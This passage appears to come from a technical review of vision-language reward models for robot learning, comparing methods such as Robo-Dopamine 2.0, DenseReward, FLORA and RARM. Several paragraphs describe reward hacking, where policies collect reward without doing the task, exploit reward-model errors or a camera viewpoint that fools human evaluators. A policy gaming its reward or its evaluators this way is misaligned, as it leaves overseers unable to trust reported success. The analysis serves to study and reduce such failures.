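The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object exploited a viewpoint to fool human evaluators, not a pretrained reward model, so *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists it under the exploitation of human perception. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a pretrained VLM, used zero-shot, judged whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut, and the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. The VLM reported success too early, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the images caused this error. Zhou and colleagues warn that embeddings affected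 by irrelevant visual factors expose a robot to reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward without doing the task. Their camera tests show that the reward changes with the view, but don't show that a policy learns to seek out a favourable view.

Errors in images can also mislead a policy when a video-generating model replaces the simulator. *WoVR* (2026) describes how such a model can produce plausible but physically wrong videos in which the task appears to succeed. Reinforcement learning then encourages the policy to exploit these errors. They differ from spurious cues, which mislead the reward model about a correct image.

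*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied reward models trained on human preferences. The models predicted preferences almost perfectly on test data but had picked up irrelevant features. Policies trained on these rewards moved into unfamiliar states, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. This is evidence that spurious cues in a reward can mislead a policy during training. The models were not pretrained on images and language, though, so the result doesn't show how often the same thing happens with a VLM.

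The stacking experiment provides the closest evidence that a policy can learn to follow a spurious cue in the scene other than the object itself. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from a particular position, and the policy learned to choose cubes from there, although the position had no bearing on whether the robot had stacked the red cube. The robot controlled this cue through its choice of cube. Luo and colleagues don't establish why the position raised the score.

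Daylight mostly adds noise to the reward because the robot can't control it, unless dim light also shrinks the difference in reward between success and failure. For a cue the robot can control, such as its own arm blocking the view, an engineer could adapt the check for wrong-object failures. This would involve running the starting policy, marking the failed attempts in which the arm hides the cup, and comparing their mean reward with the mean for the attempts they compete with. If the hidden-cup failures score higher, training should make them more frequent. To test this prediction, the engineer would train one policy with ordinary camera images and another with images from which a simulator has removed the arm, then count how often each policy blocks the view.

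## Can better data or representations remove the dependence?

Re-rendering the scene with the other objects back in place kept wrong-object failures from increasing, but that fix needs a simulator. A fix for ordinary camera images has to change the reward model's training data or what the model computes from each image.

### Altered images with unchanged labels

One repair is to edit the training images but keep their labels. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* does this with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, an image editor that follows written instructions. It labels frame i of a successful T-frame recording with the progress value gᵢ = i/(T − 1), and keeps that value after harmless edits, such as slightly rearranging the background or putting a hand in front of the camera. It also makes edits that turn the frame into a failure, such as emptying the gripper or putting a different object in it, and changes the value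 for those to −gᵢ.

The model compares two images and predicts how far the robot has moved towards or away from the goal. If the images have the values φ₁ and φ₂, the target for a gain is

(φ₂ − φ₁) / (1 − φ₁)

When the value drops from the first image to the second, the target is the change divided by φ₁ − L, where φ₁ is the first image's value and L is −1 if either image shows a failure and 0 otherwise. Halfway through a recording, a frame and its copy with a new background both have the value 0.5, so the target is 0, which trains the model to ignore the background. A copy with the wrong object in the gripper has the value −0.5, so the target is −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67, which trains the model to respond to the object.

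Training on such edits makes a model invariant only to the changes they contain. Suppose a model computes its score as w₁p + w₂b + w₃l, where p describes progress, b the background and l the lighting. If two training images differ only in b and have the same label, the model fits both best with w₂ = 0. But if l is always the same in an image and its edited copy, these pairs don't push w₃ toward 0. With w₃ = 0.4, a lighting change of 0.5 would still change the score by 0.2.

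*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* has this gap because its prompts forbid the editor to change the exposure, white balance, colour temperature or perspective. This keeps each edit clean, but the edits include nothing like the lighting and camera changes that affected VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND.

On recordings with harmless edits, the new model had a VOC of 0.906 when it saw only the two images and pictures of the start and goal. An older Robo-Dopamine model reached 0.939 with the same kind of input. The new model reached 0.958 when it also received other frames from the recording, but in this test those frames came from the unedited original. These clean frames, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have, could have let the model follow the task while paying little attention to the edited images.

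The policy experiments avoid this problem because the extra frames come from the robot's own attempt. The table shows the average success rate on three simulated tasks and the number of successful insertions by a real robot that had to put a block onto four pegs, four times in a row.

| Reward model | Simulation | Real insertions, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No edited images, no earlier frames | 72.2% | 46 |
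| Earlier frames only | 75.1% | 67 |
| Edited images only | 80.6% | 50 |
| Both | 86.8% | 71 |

Training on edited images helped a lot in simulation but added only four insertions on the real robot. The earlier frames added 21 there, probably because the same view recurs with every insertion. Each row comes from a single training run per task. The edited images include both harmless changes and failures, so the experiments can't show which kind helped. Neither experiment compares a familiar scene with an altered one.

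Edited failures can also introduce a spurious cue. If the failures were the only edited examples, a model could learn to detect blurred edges and missing shadows instead of mistakes. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* partly guards against this because it uses the same editor to make harmless changes. A model may still be able to tell failures from harmless changes by the position of the edit. Most failure edits alter the gripper or the target, while new bystander objects must be placed away from both. Occlusions are the only harmless edits that regularly change pixels around the gripper.

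### Failures made in a simulator

A simulator can produce failures with physics realistic enough for objects to slip, fall and collide. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides picking and placing into five phases: reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. Software plans a successful execution, and the method then disturbs it at a chosen point. Shifting the grasp makes the gripper close on air, random wrist rotations shake the object loose, and switching off collision avoidance makes the arm hit the table or the object. The progress label rises until the mistake and then declines.

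The disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure. A shifted grasp sometimes picks up the object anyway, so automatic checks discard attempts whose outcome doesn't match the intended one.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on about 27,000 episodes, 12,481 of them from this pipeline and the rest from one real and two simulated datasets. The model's progress estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.081, compared with 0.131 when they left all failures out of the training data. The test data contain the same kinds of failure, labeled by the same rules, so the improvement comes partly from the model having learned those rules.

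The error was much larger on DROID, the real dataset (0.259), than on the three simulated sources (0.044 to 0.081). Always answering 0.5 would do about as well on DROID if progress were spread evenly. RoboReward-8B did far worse there, at 0.484, but it hadn't learned this labelling scheme. Adding the new model to a sparse reward on a real robot raised success at stacking cups from 6 to 8 out of 10 and at putting a ball in a basket from 4 to 7 out of 10. These gains are encouraging, though each is only two or three trials.

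Simulated failures also have artefacts. Every simulated drop follows random wrist rotations, so a model could learn to predict a drop from the shaking instead of recognising the fall. The check for missed grasps requires the object to stay almost exactly where it was, which excludes misses that knock the object over. The robot collides, misses or drops the object in 59 percent of the episodes from the new pipeline, while the dataset's statistics list no failures for LIBERO, one of the other simulated sources. A model could therefore learn to associate LIBERO's visual style with success. The error was lowest on LIBERO, which is consistent with this shortcut, but successes may also be easier to score.

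None of the simulated failure types involves the wrong object, and Fang and colleagues don't test a change of appearance by itself. Recordings of real bad behaviour would avoid the simulator's artefacts.

In an earlier method, *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get more out of a small set of recorded failures. They started with a video-language model and robot videos from a few tasks in a single environment. They warned that ordinary success-or-failure training on so little data can teach a model to give high scores to the successes it has seen and low scores to everything else, including successes in a new kitchen.

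One method clusters the failed videos of each task by the similarity of their embeddings. Each cluster gets a failure prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed in front of the instruction. Training pulls successful videos towards the plain instruction and pushes them away from the instruction with a failure prompt. It also pulls together videos of humans and robots doing the same task, so that the embedding depends less on who is acting and where. The reward worked better than earlier ones for planning in Meta-World and also supported learning on new tasks with different viewpoints and objects.

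But the clusters may not correspond to causes of failure. If half of the failures happened in the evening, the clustering could separate dark videos from bright ones. This risk was limited in a dataset from one environment but would grow with more varied recordings.

A more common answer is to train on large, varied datasets. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM on 24 sources of robot and human video, using the time in the video as the label. Training a policy on the model's progress score raised the policy's success on held-out simulated tasks from 55.6 to 58.9 percent. They didn't test changes to a scene's appearance alone, so it is unclear whether the variety made the score less dependent on scenery.

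### Tracking objects instead of pixels

Another approach removes appearance before computing the reward. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with FLORA, a different system from Nvidia's Flora-Rewarder. FLORA needs five successful demonstrations of a task.

First, a person or an object detector marks the relevant regions in one picture, such as the gripper, the box and its lid. At the start of each new attempt, DINOv2 finds the matching regions in the new image. A tracker then follows points on these regions in three dimensions, and the method expresses their positions relative to an object. The reward uses only these positions.

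It is easy to see why this helps with a moved camera. Turning the camera by a rotation Q and shifting it by t changes the coordinates of a point from x to Qx + t, but the distance between two points stays the same:

‖(Qx + t) − (Qy + t)‖ = ‖Q(x − y)‖ = ‖x − y‖

The distance from the gripper to the lid also does not change with the wallpaper behind them. This invariance depends on accurate tracking, however, because the DINOv2 matching and the tracker still take ordinary images as input.

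A language model writes a short program that turns the positions into a progress value φ. A numerical search tunes the program's thresholds and weights, and the language model then revises the code based on the results. The method uses three demonstrations for tuning and two for checking. The search favours programs that correctly identify the current step of the task and produce a progress value that rises over time.

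FLORA rewards changes in progress instead of progress itself. If R is a success signal, the reward is

R + γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)

plus a similar term for milestones. A robot that hovers at φ = 0.9 would collect 0.9 at every step if it received φ directly. With the difference and γ = 1, it earns nothing more after it arrives. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that adding such differences doesn't change which policy is best.

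Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they say that this eliminates reward hacking "by construction". The theorem guarantees that the best policy for R stays the same, so any flaws in R remain. Their real-robot experiments use a classifier as the success signal, and a policy could still exploit the classifier's false positives.

Xu and colleagues tested reward models on successful, partly successful and random attempts at eight simulated Meta-World tasks. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's ranking of the attempts and the simulator's.

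| Reward | Usual scene | Objects and gripper moved 40 cm | Camera turned 30° | New object colour and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| VLC | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

FLORA has the best ranking in every column, but it also loses the most when the scene changes. Its score with new colours and sizes is the same as ReWiND's in the usual scene. The average difference between its rewards for successes and failures also shrinks from 0.80 to 0.32. A reward that depended only on positions shouldn't respond to a new colour. The new sizes could be responsible, because they change the distances the program measures, or DINOv2 may have marked the wrong points. Changing colour and size separately would settle this.

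The real-robot results are more impressive. Xu and colleagues learned a reward for opening a box and reused it to train policies in changed scenes, with 30 minutes of training each. The numbers of successes are out of 20:

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by almost 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
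| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

With the original box and camera, ReWiND's policy succeeded 8 times out of 20 after 20 minutes and every time after 40, so ReWiND could teach the task in a familiar scene. The contrast with the new boxes is strong evidence that a reward that depends less on appearance can help a policy learn. But the evidence covers only one task, and none of the tests changes only the lighting or only the background.

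Removing appearance from the input didn't by itself make the reward sensitive to failure. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same point tracks. The correlation between score and time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The network was trained only on successful demonstrations, so it learned how a success unfolds but not how to score failed attempts.

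The demonstrations also need to cover different positions. On a lever-pulling task, using demonstrations from only an eighth of the usual range lowered the ranking score for moved objects from 0.92 to 0.17. Occlusion can interrupt the tracking, but the simulated tests kept the gripper and objects in view. FLORA also penalises the robot when it has to pull back a jammed peg. Some outcomes have no position to track. For example, a program that follows a rag would have trouble telling whether the stain is gone.

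### Rewarding only confident matches

A reward model can also withhold the reward when an image looks too unfamiliar to judge, instead of removing the unfamiliar features. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with one successful demonstration per task. Its model compares pairs of five-frame clips and was trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without any robot data. It learns to match clips from the same part of a video and to reject clips from other parts, other videos and the same part played backwards. Random crops and colour changes, chosen separately for each clip, should teach it to match clips that look somewhat different.

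When a robot is learning a task, RARM compares its latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and finds the best match, clip j. The match counts only if its score reaches the threshold

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5

where mⱼ is the highest score that clip j gets when RARM compares the demonstration with itself. If clip j also lies further along than any earlier confident match, the robot earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

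Suppose mⱼ is 2.0, so the threshold is 1.5, and a correct movement normally scores 1.9. If glare lowers every match score by 0.3, the movement scores 1.6 and the robot still gets the full reward. If glare lowers the scores by 0.5, the movement scores 1.4 and the robot gets nothing. Small changes therefore don't affect the reward, while a large change causes missed successes instead of false positives. Missing a success is usually the better error, but a robot in a very different room may never receive a reward.

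The threshold can't filter out wrong matches with high scores. If a cup behind the plate looks almost exactly like the end of the demonstration, it gets a high match score and RARM rewards it.

RARM's most direct test of appearance used one recording of a real robot successfully folding a shirt. Yang and colleagues digitally altered it in four ways, adding white glare spots, a green tint, a black box over part of the image, or a perspective warp to imitate a tilted camera. They compared each altered recording with a different, unaltered demonstration. The estimated progress stayed close to a straight rising line in all four cases.

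This is weak evidence for robustness, since it involves a single successful recording and the paper shows curves without error figures. By design, RARM's progress estimate can't fall, which makes a rising curve easier to get. The green tint resembles the colour changes used in training, and a perspective warp can't reveal or hide surfaces the way moving a real camera would. Above all, the test includes no altered recording of a failure, so it doesn't show that RARM can still tell success from failure under glare.

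In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on one successful and one failed attempt at folding the shirt under normal conditions. They scored every model the same way, giving one point each time its progress estimate reached a new high. The failure earned 50 percent as much as the success with RARM, and 82 to 97 percent as much with VIP, Robo-Dopamine, Robometer and GVL. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failure almost twice as much as the success, so at least in this pair of attempts, the threshold turned a harmful reward into a useful one.

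RARM also seems to work for training. After 90 practice attempts on the shirt, the robot succeeded 25 times out of 30 with RARM, 9 with Robometer's reward and 7 with only a success signal. Lighting and background clutter varied during the real-robot training, but not in a controlled way. Yang and colleagues expect RARM to be less robust under large changes of viewpoint or scene.

### When the instruction names the feature

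All of these repairs require choosing which features the reward model should ignore, which can cause errors when the instruction names one of those features. If two cubes differ only in colour, a reward model that is completely invariant to colour gives the same score to a stack with the red cube and a stack with the blue one, so its AUROC for "stack the red cube" is exactly 0.5.

RARM's results suggest that this drawback could be real. In one simulated task, a policy trained with RARM's rewards learned about equally well when the demonstration showed an object of a different colour, shape and texture. This is useful when the only available demonstration video shows a different object, but the same tolerance may lead the model to reward a robot for picking up the wrong one. RARM also takes no instruction as input, so changing "red" to "blue" in the instruction can't affect its score.

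Zhang and colleagues note that words often don't specify the physical details of a task, while a goal picture or demonstration does but makes the score sensitive to viewpoint, object appearance and layout.

The methods give the instruction different amounts of influence:

| Method | What determines which features the reward ignores | Can the instruction change this? |
|---|---|---|
| RARM | Crops and colour changes in training | No |
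| FLORA | The choice of regions to track | Only if somebody marks new regions |
| *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* | A list of permitted edits | Partly, through the choice of edits |
| Re-rendering | The objects that the instruction names | Yes, in a simulator |

FLORA relies on a person to decide which regions to mark. The person can mark the red cube, but DINOv2 then has to find it again in every new attempt. If DINOv2 marks the blue cube by mistake, the program will give full credit for stacking the wrong cube perfectly. Xu and colleagues don't report a test with a decoy.

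DiTaR uses the instruction during training to separate relevant from irrelevant changes. AnyviewMeter largely avoids the dilemma because it gives the model extra information about the camera instead of removing anything from the image.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* goes further than RARM or FLORA in adapting its training data to the instruction. If the instruction names a colour, the method protects the target's colour from edits. If several objects are valid targets, it avoids swapping one object for another where it can. It also creates wrong-object failures, so the training data includes examples in which an object's identity matters.

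Those failures are fairly easy to recognize, however. When the editor replaces an object in the gripper, the new one must differ in category, main colour and outline. A model can learn from this to reject a shoe in place of a cup, but it gets little practice telling apart two similar red cubes. For opening and closing tasks, the method makes only harmless edits, not failures. Its edited data therefore contains no wrong-drawer failures, which became more frequent when Luo and colleagues trained policies on Robometer's reward.

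The colour edits also never alter the target, even when the instruction doesn't mention its colour. This avoids wrong labels, but it leaves out examples that could teach a model that a repainted drawer is still a drawer and, more generally, when colour matters.

An engineer could train on those cases by recolouring the target and pairing each edited image with two instructions. If the target is a red cube, a stack with the repainted cube keeps its progress value for "stack the cube" but becomes a failure for "stack the red cube". A model can't get both labels right by always ignoring colour or always responding to it. Pairs like these would also make a good test if their scenes and colours don't appear in the training data.
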